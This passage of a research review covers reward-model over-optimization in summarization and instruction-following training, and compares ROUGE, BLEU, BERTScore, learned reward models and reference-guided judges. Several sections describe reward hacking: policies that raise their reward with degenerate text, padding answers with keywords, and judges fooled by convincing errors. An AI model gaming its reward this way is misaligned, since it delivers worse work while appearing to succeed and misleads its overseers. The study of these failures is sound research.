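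This is good evidence that, once a model writes reasonable summaries, training on comparisons improves it in ways that more imitation doesn't. Raters in this project also judged how good each summary was for its length, which reduces the reward for simply writing more. But passages from novels are unlike Reddit posts, so the result doesn't establish how much of the gap between 61% and 43% would have remained if the supervised model had learned from well-written summaries.

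People rated the 175-billion-parameter policies' summaries of whole books significantly higher than those of the supervised model of the same size. The gain was smaller at 6 billion parameters. The policies still scored far below human writers. Slightly more than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and more than 15% scored 5.

The large policies also scored higher on ROUGE. The table gives scores on BookSum, a public dataset of book summaries. T5 and BertExt are supervised models that other researchers had tested on BookSum.

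| Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| BertExt, extractive | 36.71 | 6.16 | 13.40 |
| T5, 11B, trained on BookSum | 39.46 | 7.69 | 13.77 |
| 6B human-feedback policy | 36.79 | 7.22 | 14.84 |
| 175B policy, trained on all steps | 41.51 | 10.46 | 16.88 |
| 175B policy, trained on the early steps for each book | 43.19 | 10.63 | 17.10 |

Training on human feedback evidently doesn't have to produce summaries with poor ROUGE scores. However, ROUGE scores and human ratings agree less closely here than they first appear to. The two 175-billion-parameter policies were about 16 times the size of T5, which may explain their lead, since the 6-billion-parameter policy had a lower ROUGE-1 score than T5. Wu and colleagues don't report BookSum scores for their own supervised models, so their results don't show whether human feedback raised or lowered ROUGE. The raters also read the final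 summaries, but these were much shorter than BookSum's references, so the ROUGE scores come from longer texts made by joining the summaries from the step before.

### Better automatic rewards as an alternative

ROUGE was also a weak baseline. Gehrmann points out that by 2020 researchers had developed metrics that compare meaning instead of exact words, and that using some of them as training rewards had produced much less broken language than using ROUGE. Stiennon and colleagues did not compare their reward models with any of these metrics, or test the reward models on existing datasets of human preferences.

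The omission of metrics like BERTScore matters because the reward models differ from ROUGE both in being built on large language models that can recognize a paraphrase and in having learned from human choices. BERTScore can also recognize a paraphrase, but it has not learned from human choices. Li and colleagues had already found that people preferred summaries from models trained on BERTScore to summaries from models trained on ROUGE. Human comparisons are expensive, so it would be useful to know how much of the improvement a metric like BERTScore could have delivered without them.

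In Böhm's correlation study, comparing BERT's vectors for a summary and its reference predicted human ratings barely better than ROUGE-1 did, while the network that learned from ratings, also using BERT's vectors, did much better. That suggests the ratings contributed most of the gain. But comparing one vector per text is cruder than matching individual tokens, as BERTScore does, and neither project had people compare summaries optimized for BERTScore with summaries optimized for a reward model.

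## How summary quality falls when a reward is optimized too far

In the best-of-N comparison, summaries chosen by reward models kept improving for longer than those chosen by ROUGE, but eventually they got worse too. Researchers call this over-optimization, where the score keeps rising while people judge the summaries to be worse. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

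### Why selection favours a score's errors

An imperfect score reflects both a summary's quality and some error. The highest-scoring summary out of many is usually better than average, but its score is usually too high, because an error in its favour helped put it first. The more summaries are compared, the larger the error in the top score tends to be.

A simple model shows how much real quality remains. Suppose that the score $S$ and the quality $Q$ of a model's summaries are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, and measure each in standard deviations from its average. Then

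$$Q = \rho S + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ averages zero and is independent of $S$. Picking the summary with the highest score raises $S$ but leaves $\varepsilon$ at zero on average, so the expected quality of the pick is

$$\mathbb{E}[Q_{\text{best}}] = \rho\; \mathbb{E}[\max(S_1, \dots, S_N)]$$

On average, the highest of 16 normal draws lies 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Böhm and colleagues found Pearson correlations with human ratings of 0.304 for ROUGE-1 and 0.531 for their learned reward. The table gives the expected gains in quality, in standard deviations.

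| Samples | Highest score | Gain with ROUGE-1 | Gain with the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.71 | 1.24 |
| 2,048 | 3.44 | 1.05 | 1.83 |

In this model, ROUGE-1 would need about 600 samples to match the learned reward with 16. These numbers are only illustrative. Both correlations would probably be lower among samples from a single model, although noise in the human ratings also lowers the measured values.

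The score itself rises much more than quality does. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score that equals quality plus independent noise. If both are normal, the share of any rise in the score that is real is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(\text{quality})}{\text{Var}(\text{quality}) + \text{Var}(\text{noise})} = \rho^2$$

With the same two correlations, about 9% of the gain in ROUGE-1 and 28% of the gain in the learned reward would be real, and the rest would be error.

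### Summaries that the reward model liked and people did not

The normal model predicts that as long as the score and summary quality are positively correlated, more optimization always improves quality, if only a little. In the experiments, quality peaked and then declined, so the score's errors must be larger, or of a different kind, for the summaries that result from heavy optimization.

Stiennon and colleagues tested the effects of over-optimization by using reinforcement learning to train a range of policies on an earlier version of their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model. They varied the KL penalty so that some policies stayed close to the supervised model and others moved far from it. Raters then compared each policy's summaries with the references. The summaries improved under light optimization. With more optimization, human preference fell increasingly short of the reward model's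 predictions, and eventually the reward model became anti-correlated with human preference.

The published samples come from a policy about 250 nats from the supervised model, compared with 14 to 18 nats for the project's final policies. They are long, ungrammatical and nearly identical in form. Most begin with a complaint that someone is stubbornly delaying or refusing something, followed by a row of question marks, a misspelled remark about the harm this causes, and a profane plea for help. Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts.

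This failure differs from the broken-off sentences that ROUGE training produced, but both reflect weaknesses in the score being optimized. This earlier reward model may have shared the final version's bias toward needless requests for advice, which would help explain the pleas for help.

Gao and colleagues call this kind of failure extremal Goodhart, a term from an existing classification of Goodhart effects. A reward model learns from ordinary outputs, and a pattern that holds among them may not hold for unusual ones. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimization then produces answers far longer than any in that data. Increasing random noise equally across all outputs would slow the improvement but not reverse it.

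### Gao and colleagues' gold reward model

Measuring the peak precisely requires many human judgments. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided collecting them by using a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which trained language models to follow instructions. It scored 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the higher-scoring output in each pair was labelled as preferred. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on nine-tenths of the pairs and held out the rest. They then optimized policies against a proxy and measured the results with the gold model.

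They described the results in terms of $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. The gold reward, set to zero at the start, followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. For best-of-N, $d$ is roughly $\sqrt{\ln N}$ and the highest of $N$ normal draws is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, so the normal model corresponds to a straight line in $d$. That is the $\alpha$ term alone, and $\beta$ captures what the normal model leaves out.

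The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gold reward is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. Halving $\beta$ would double the highest achievable gain and move the peak to four times the KL divergence. The gain returns to zero at twice the peak's value of $d$. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and falls more gradually.

Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data, not because a theory predicted them. But the best-of-N formula, which they settled on after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

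Larger proxies were harder to over-optimize, and $\beta$ fell smoothly as their size increased. More data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons gave a substantial improvement, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference. A larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

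The outputs were answers to general instructions, not summaries, and the gold model was a neural network. This design can measure how far a proxy departs from its labels, but not whether the labels match what people want. A mismatch between labels and what people want was the problem with Ziegler and colleagues' copying model.

### Newer reward models and judges

The same rise and fall also occurs with newer training methods. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models (2026)*, a survey, cites evidence that direct preference optimization (DPO) also degrades at high KL divergence, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. The survey also cites a result showing that this pattern is inevitable for a broad class of best-of-N and similar methods. That result must depend on some assumption about the score's errors, because quality never declines under the normal model.

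Language-model judges can be over-optimized too. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to train policies that write short stories. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge chose between them, and DPO updated the policy on that choice. The gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict which of two human-written stories had received more votes on Reddit.

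In one run, a policy trained with a reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the gold model would rate the earlier version's story higher about 85% of the time. Across eight settings, policies trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, while those trained with verdict-only judges lost 60. With the same size of reasoning judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked after about 130 training steps and a 4-billion-parameter policy after about 320.

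The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model on human-written stories more often than the verdict-only judges did, but policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached higher peak ratings in seven of the eight settings. Accuracy was also a poor guide for choosing between versions of a reasoning judge. A version that agreed with the gold model 79.2% of the time was a better training reward than a later one that agreed 82.3% of the time. This is consistent with Razin and colleagues' argument that accuracy on a fixed test is not enough to make a good training reward.

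The difference between the two kinds of judge is less certain than the decline. The gold model also gave only verdicts and came from the same family as the judges, so it may have favored the same kinds of output as the verdict-only ones. When Raychev and colleagues had a different judge compare the best outputs of both kinds of policy, it chose those from verdict-only training in just 42 of 80 cases. They did not have people compare the outputs. Outputs with high gold ratings could also lack variety. In one setting, 94% of the outputs from the best verdict-only policy began with the same line.

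A judge may also reward how convincing a text sounds. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) studied policies optimized against judges that had no reference answer, and found that judges from other model families also missed the resulting errors. The equivalent risk in summarization would be a fluent summary containing a plausible but invented detail. None of these 2026 experiments trained summarizers, so it is still unknown how quickly a current judge would fail on summaries.

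### How much optimization the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far to optimize a reward model trained on a given number of comparisons. They assumed that the quality of possible responses is normally distributed, and proved an upper limit on how much a policy can gain:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

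Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Either quantity inside the brackets can limit improvement. A policy that stays close to its starting point cannot improve much, and once a policy has used up the information in the comparisons, raising $K$ further can only add risk.

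The limit set by the data grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. If every response were relevant, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise it by only about 40%.

To test the prediction, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-N reached with up to 8,192 samples. These peaks rose roughly in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, which explained 97% to 99% of their variation when the labels had no noise. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The results concern the height of the peak and provide little information about how steeply the gold reward falls after it.

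### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is the KL penalty, which needs no new human judgments, although someone has to choose its strength. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty only had the same effect as early stopping. The trained model ended up closer to the starting model, but at any given KL divergence the gold reward was no higher than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

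A penalty that is too strong also prevents real improvement. When Raychev and colleagues varied the equivalent setting in DPO, the weakest setting they tried gave the best gold rating, 1,122, and the strongest gave 357, in the part of training for which they had KL estimates.

Aouad and colleagues suggest allowing a KL divergence of about $\ln(pM)$, which is at most 11 nats for the 64,832 comparisons in OpenAI's final summarization dataset. The final policies exceeded that limit, and people liked their summaries. But the rule may not apply directly to reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare the two methods.

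Early stopping means saving the policy at several points in training and keeping the best version. People have to judge the summaries to find that version, because the reward is still rising when quality starts to fall. If one version beats the references 65% of the time and another 60%, it takes about 700 comparisons of each for the difference to be statistically significant. This is affordable for a few versions, but early stopping doesn't raise the highest quality that training reaches.

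Fresh human comparisons can raise the peak. After some training, researchers collect judgments of the new policy's outputs, retrain the reward model on all the data, and continue. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If a policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the total gold reward is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \ln\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d) + \beta d \ln k$$

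The last term is the gain from retraining. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so going from four rounds to eight helps only as much as going from one to two. The calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last and that the distances can be summed. Gao and colleagues did not test it. The 2026 survey also reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

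Stiennon and colleagues trained their final reward model on over 17,000 more comparisons than they had used for the same-size model in their over-optimization experiment. About 12,000 of the added comparisons included at least one summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning on the earlier model. They also improved the training settings and cleaned the data, so their results do not isolate the effect of the new comparisons. Adding comparisons requires more hours of paid rating and another round of training for both the reward model and the policy.

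*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) studies ensembles, a remedy that needs no new ratings. Researchers train several reward models and combine their scores, for example by averaging them or taking the lowest. If one model scores a poor summary too highly, the others may not. Training and running five models takes about five times as much computation as one, and the ensemble helps less when the models share more of their errors.

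The normal model can be used to estimate how much shared errors matter. If five rewards each had Böhm and colleagues' correlation of 0.531 and their errors were independent, their average would have a correlation of 0.81, and best-of-16 would gain 1.44 standard deviations instead of the 0.94 from a single reward. If half of each model's error variance were common to all five, the correlation would be only 0.63 and the gain 1.11. Reward models that learn from the same comparisons probably share many errors. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* cites two studies as evidence that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but don't eliminate it.

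Of these remedies, only collecting new human comparisons corrects the reward's errors, and it works only for a learned reward. When a rater rejects a summary that ends in a needless plea for help, that choice becomes training data, and the next reward model can score such endings lower. ROUGE has no parameters to retrain, so if a policy raises its score by adding words that are likely to match the reference summary, human judgments against the result can't change the formula. Researchers can only work around the problem, as they did by adding an imitation term or blocking repeated phrases.

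## Experiments that change the reference summaries

Researchers can't retrain ROUGE, but they can change the reference summaries it uses. If a reference is poor, even a perfect measure of similarity to it will reward poor summaries. ROUGE's failures could therefore come from counting words, the references, or both. To find out which, researchers have to change one and keep the other fixed.

### The highlights in CNN/DailyMail

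Stiennon and colleagues examined the CNN/DailyMail references after their raters had scored them lower than the first three sentences of the article, at 5.54 to 6.23 out of 7. Part of the gap came from length. A regression estimated that each extra 100 characters added 0.34 points to the rating of the opening sentences, which were about half as long again as the references. Cutting them to the length of the references would therefore cost

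$$\frac{475 - 314}{100} \times 0.34 \approx 0.55$$

points and leave them at 5.68, still slightly above the references. A program that imitated the references perfectly would do no better than one that copies three sentences.

The researchers then checked whether the raters had made a mistake. In 20 of 143 comparisons, the raters had scored the opening sentences at least 3 points higher than the reference, and the researchers found their explanations reasonable. Thirteen of these 20 references left out a key point of the article. Ten added information that the article did not contain, so at least three had both faults. The references are "highlights" from the news sites, often written for someone who has already seen the headline. The dataset doesn't include headlines, so the added information looks invented to a rater who has only the article.

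These were the most lopsided cases, not a random sample, so they don't show how common the faults are. Removing them would raise the references' relative score by about 0.5 points, although removing only cases that the references lost is bound to raise their score. Stiennon and colleagues considered the effect large compared with the differences between models.

A reference like this distorts ROUGE scores in two ways. If it leaves out the key point, a candidate that includes the point gets no credit for those words and loses precision. If it contains a fact from outside the article, a candidate can match those words only by luck or by making something up. Models trained to imitate the highlights learn their length and phrasing, but prompted language models do not. *LLM-ReSum* (2026), a study of language models that evaluate and revise their own summaries, notes that people substantially prefer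 summaries by prompted models such as GPT-3, even though these summaries get much lower ROUGE scores than those by older models trained for the task.

Other datasets have better references. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* compared references with summaries from five language models available in spring 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The sources were Chinese web novels, scientific papers, groups of news articles, recorded research talks and EU laws. People ranked the reference above a given model's summary 66% to 90% of the time.

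The same study also replaced the references. Crowd workers wrote 120 new summaries, 24 for each dataset, without AI tools and with up to two hours per summary. On every dataset, the new summaries led the models in informativeness and faithfulness by more than the original references did, but the difference was only 0.03 to 0.09 points on a 5-point scale. The paper's explanation is that the models may have seen the original references in training. The difference could equally well come from the detailed instructions, which the new writers and the models were given but the original writers were not. It could also be noise, since there were only 24 new summaries per dataset.

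### When good references disagree

Good references can still cause problems, because two careful writers may choose different facts. Suppose a storm has closed a town's schools and cut its power. One writer summarizes this as "storm closes schools" and another as "storm cuts power". The table gives the ROUGE-1 F1 of four candidates against each reference.

| Candidate | Against "storm closes schools" | Against "storm cuts power" | Average |
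|---|---|---|---|
| storm closes schools | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| storm cuts power | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| storm closes schools and cuts power | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| storm closes power | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

All four average 0.67, including the last, which is nonsense. No text can average more than 0.75, which is the score for listing the five different words without "and". ROUGE-2 does better in this case, giving the nonsense an average of 0.25 and each reference 0.50. Taking the higher of the two scores instead of the average would give both references a perfect ROUGE-1, but the summary that reports both facts would still tie with the nonsense.

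Schluter (2017), in *The limits of automatic summarisation according to ROUGE*, showed that when scores are averaged over references, a summary can get a perfect score only if all the references contain exactly the same n-grams. In one set of four references from DUC 2004, a single reference had about 60 different word stems and the four together had about 160, of which 136 could get only partial credit.

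People do badly on ROUGE, and sentences copied from articles can score far higher than a person's own summary of the same articles. When Schluter scored one human reference against the other three, it averaged 39.92 on ROUGE-1 and 9.39 on ROUGE-2. A simple program that could see the references repeatedly added the article sentence that raised its score most relative to the sentence's length. It reached 50.5 on ROUGE-1 when aiming for ROUGE-1, and 19.61 on ROUGE-2 when aiming for ROUGE-2.

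The highest score that copying can reach also depends on the dataset. For ROUGE-1, it was about 50 on DUC 2004, 64 on Wikipedia articles and 84 on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. A ROUGE-1 score of 45 might therefore be close to the limit on DUC 2004 but poor on the court judgments.

### More references, and newer summaries

*References Matter* measured how much the choice of reference affects ROUGE, using three datasets with several human-written references per document: *SummEval* with 11, DUC 2004 with mostly four, and GUMSum, which covers 12 genres from academic writing to conversation, with five. References scored against the others for the same document averaged only 25 to 29 out of 100 on ROUGE-L. On *SummEval*, the ROUGE-1 scores of the best and worst references for an article differed by about 35 points on average, while the scores of all the systems' summaries spanned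 less than 20 points.

The researchers then drew random references for every document, ranked the summarization systems by their scores, and repeated this 100 times. With one reference per document, ROUGE and BLEU rankings from different draws agreed only weakly to moderately on *SummEval* and GUMSum, and some pairs were negatively correlated. Rankings on DUC 2004 were much more stable, perhaps because its summaries are very short. When each candidate got its best score over the references, ROUGE needed 5 to 10 references on *SummEval* to be as stable as BERTScore with one. Averaging over references gave more stable rankings than taking the best score, despite the problem that Schluter described.

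Some of the improvement from adding references comes from overlap between the samples. Any two samples of 10 references out of 11 share at least nine, so their rankings have to be similar. The single-reference results don't have this problem, and most datasets provide only one reference.

A stable ranking can also be wrong. BLEURT, which was trained on ratings of translations, gave some of the most stable rankings, but with one reference its scores for individual *SummEval* summaries typically correlated less well with the experts' ratings than ROUGE's did. With more references, it overtook the n-gram metrics. A learned metric can therefore depend on good references as much as an n-gram metric does.

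More references also raised the other metrics' correlation with the expert ratings on *SummEval*, whose summaries came from systems built between 2017 and 2019. For GUMSum, the researchers collected new ratings of summaries by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and two smaller language models. The correlations were lower for these summaries, and extra references had no effect or lowered them slightly.

This may be because the models' summaries were already about as good as the human references. On relevance, the four models averaged between 4.07 and 4.26 out of 5, and the references averaged 4.22. At that level, as with OpenAI's best Reddit summaries, similarity to a reference is a poor measure of quality. But the age of the summarizers may not be the only cause, since differences this small are hard to detect and GUMSum covers more genres than news.

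### BLEU with references written by language models

If references no better than the candidates are the problem, stronger references should help. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, tested this on general requests to chatbots, with references written by language models. Their metric was BLEU, which combines the precision of 1-grams to 4-grams:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

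Here $p_n$ is the share of the candidate's n-grams that match a reference, $c$ is the candidate's length, and $r$ is the length of the reference closest to it in length. With several references, an n-gram can match any of them, so BLEU, unlike Schluter's ROUGE, does not average disagreements between references. In the storm example, a version of BLEU that stops at 2-grams gives both references a score of 1.0. But the summary that reports both facts still ties with the nonsense, at 0.71.

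The researchers used 889 requests from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two models and choose the better one. They measured how often each score was higher for the answer the user chose.

| Score | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from a 0.5-billion-parameter model | 60.9% |
| Always choosing the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
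| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, references from five models | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

(The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model.) With 889 requests, each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, so BLEU with five references is close to the reward models, and their ranking is uncertain.

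The comparison between single references is the most informative because the answers, the users' choices and the formula all stayed the same. A better reference alone raised agreement by more than 11 points. Changing the formula had much less effect. With one reference from Claude, ROUGE-L and BERTScore agreed with users about as often as BLEU did.

A strong model doesn't always write a good reference. Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the answers, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's. Across the reference models, BLEU agreed with users less often as the difference in length grew (a correlation of −0.78).

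These figures are much higher than ROUGE's 57% on Reddit summaries, but the Reddit test used pairs written by a single model, which are harder to tell apart than Chatbot Arena's pairs from different models.

### Training on BLEU

Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as a training reward. Their method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the policy write several answers to each request, eight in this case, and compares each answer's reward $R_k$ with the rest of its group:

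$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_8)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_8)}$$

The group's average reward serves as the baseline, and dividing by the standard deviation puts BLEU and a reward model on the same scale.

They trained three models on the 5,000 requests, from a pool of 50,000, for which the untrained model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. Most requests in the pool were about writing. For comparison, they also trained the same models to imitate the references, and trained them with rewards that came from the 8-billion-parameter reward model or were random. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks of general requests, graded by GPT-4.1-mini.

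| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Imitation | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

BLEU produced 89% of the reward model's improvement on the larger Qwen model and 61% on the smaller one. On Llama, BLEU did slightly better than the reward model, but imitation beat both. Llama had already imitated the whole pool before these experiments, because it could barely handle chat requests otherwise. The results with random rewards show that the gains on Qwen did not come from the training procedure alone.

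Training with BLEU as the reward did not produce the broken text that ROUGE rewards had produced in 2017 and 2019. As measured by an automatic fact-checking method, Qwen2.5-7B trained with BLEU was more accurate than the version trained with the reward model on two of three question sets, and about equally accurate on the third.

The evidence from human readers is more limited. Two of the paper's co-authors, who didn't know which model had written which answer, compared 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions. One judged the BLEU version at least as good in 67.5% of pairs and the other in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second judge preferred the reward model's version in the remaining 47.5%. The two versions may well be about equally good, but such a small test could miss a moderate difference.

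### The same references with different scores

*BLEUBERI* shows that word overlap can work with strong references, but not how much a better way of using those references would add. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept the references fixed and changed the score. DeepSeek-V3 wrote reference answers to about 60,000 general requests, and two smaller, much weaker models first learned to imitate these answers. Each model then wrote five new answers to every request, and DPO trained it to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one.

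One of the scores came from a language-model judge, which was the imitation-trained model prompted to compare two answers with the reference in view. The table gives results on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks where a strong language model compares each answer with one by GPT-4.

| Score used in the second stage | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
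|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Judge without the reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Judge with the reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

ROUGE improved on imitation in all four columns. Its gain was 60% to 70% of the reward model's on Arena-Hard but only about 12% on AlpacaEval. Replacing ROUGE with a judge given the same references added 17 to 19 points on AlpacaEval and almost 7 on Arena-Hard. Counting overlapping words therefore misses much of the information in the references, even when they are strong.

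The judge with the reference matched the reward model without human ratings of its own. A separate test suggests that the reference made it more accurate. Shi and colleagues had 11 open-weight models judge pairs of texts from five collections of human preferences, with GPT-4o supplying the references. On average, the judges agreed with people 73.7% of the time without a reference and 79.1% with one. The prompt had to explain how to use the reference, as agreement was only 74.0% and 74.8% with two earlier prompts that included one but gave little guidance.

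Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, kept the word matching but restricted it to words that matter. A language model lists the key points of each reference and picks out keywords for each point, about 15% of the reference's text in all. If $K_z^m$ is the sequence of keywords for point $m$ in the reference $z$, and $K_y^m$ is the sequence of those keywords found in the policy's answer $y$, the reward for content is

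$$r_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\text{LCS}(K_z^m, K_y^m)}{\max(|K_z^m|, |K_y^m|)}$$

This is close to ROUGE-L calculated on keywords alone. A second reward uses short programs, also written by a language model, to check length, formatting and other features of style.

On Qwen2.5-7B, the combined reward averaged 39.8 over five benchmarks, compared with 37.3 for a reward model, 36.3 for imitation and 31.6 for plain BLEU. On the 3-billion-parameter model, the keyword reward without the style checks reached 28.3, close to the reward model's 28.8 and well above BLEU's 23.8. Choosing the keywords at random instead of by meaning lowered the full method's score by 4.1 points.

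BLEU did worse than imitation here, but Chang and colleagues had found the opposite on the same Qwen models. Their imitation baseline was much weaker, gaining 5.7 points on Qwen2.5-7B. Jiang and colleagues' baseline gained 24.7 points, using references that GPT-4o-mini had written in a consistent style. The two studies also used different benchmarks, and Jiang and colleagues trained on randomly chosen requests instead of hard ones. Whether BLEU beats imitation therefore seems to depend on the setup.

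Word matching also remains easy to exploit, even with strong references. When Jiang and colleagues rewarded the policy for the share of keywords that appeared anywhere in its answer, it learned to write extremely long answers that included as many keywords as possible. The smaller model's average score fell from 31.1 to 17.8, slightly lower than with no content reward. ROUGE recall has the same weakness.

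Learned rewards that use a reference are spreading to other kinds of writing. In *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, Su, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write peer reviews of scientific papers. They compared the generated reviews with expert reviews using a reranker, a model that scores how closely two texts correspond, instead of BLEU.

### From chatbot requests to summaries

These results undermine the general claim that n-gram overlap is useless as a reward for modern language models. They provide less evidence about summarization, because *BLEUBERI* and the two 2026 studies trained and tested models on following general instructions.

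Many instructions leave little choice about what a good answer contains. In one example from Chang and colleagues, a user asks for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The better answer gets a higher BLEU score because it shares the number 6.1 and the language headings with the reference. Two good summaries of a long article can have much less in common, as the human references in *References Matter* did. BLEU also matched the reward models' choices least often in mathematics, where the same answer can take many forms. But it matched them most often in writing and code, and training on it did not hurt creative tasks, so BLEU can sometimes work even when good answers vary.

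The closest evidence on summaries comes from one of Shi and colleagues' five collections, in which people compared summaries written to specific instructions. Giving the judges a reference raised their agreement with people from 71.0% to 74.5%, a smaller gain than the average across all five collections. This result is for judges that read the reference, not for ROUGE, and Shi and colleagues did not use these summaries for training.

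Strong references also bring in human preferences. Claude, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had all learned from preference data before they wrote any references, so a text that resembles theirs resembles what people have preferred. BLEU then needs no reward model, but it relies on the human judgments used to train those models. This applies fully to the test on Chatbot Arena, but less to Chang and colleagues' main training runs, because people had written 45% of the references in the pool. Preference-trained models therefore don't fully explain BLEU's success.

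In the 2026 studies, the references were also much better than anything the trained models could write. DeepSeek-V3 scores 84.8 on AlpacaEval and 94.9 on Arena-Hard, while the best Llama model trained on its answers reached about 74 and 59. A model that far below its references can improve a lot by imitating them before imitation stops helping. By contrast, the best Reddit summarizers of 2020 already wrote summaries that people preferred to the references. Developers of the strongest models would face the same problem, because they have no better model to write the references.

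Shi and colleagues also tried weaker references, written by GPT-4o-mini. With the reference-reading judge, Llama's AlpacaEval score fell from 73.1 to 44.4. Most of the loss came from the imitation stage, where the score fell from 53.9 to 28.7. Training with the judge then added 15.7 points, compared with 19.2 with the stronger references, so this gain depended less on reference quality than the imitation score did. Shi and colleagues did not repeat the test with ROUGE as the reward.

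A direct test for summarization would be to train one summarizer on ROUGE with strong references and another on a reward model, then have readers compare their summaries. The references would no longer be the main expense, since Shi and colleagues paid about $40 for DeepSeek-V3's answers to all 60,000 requests.
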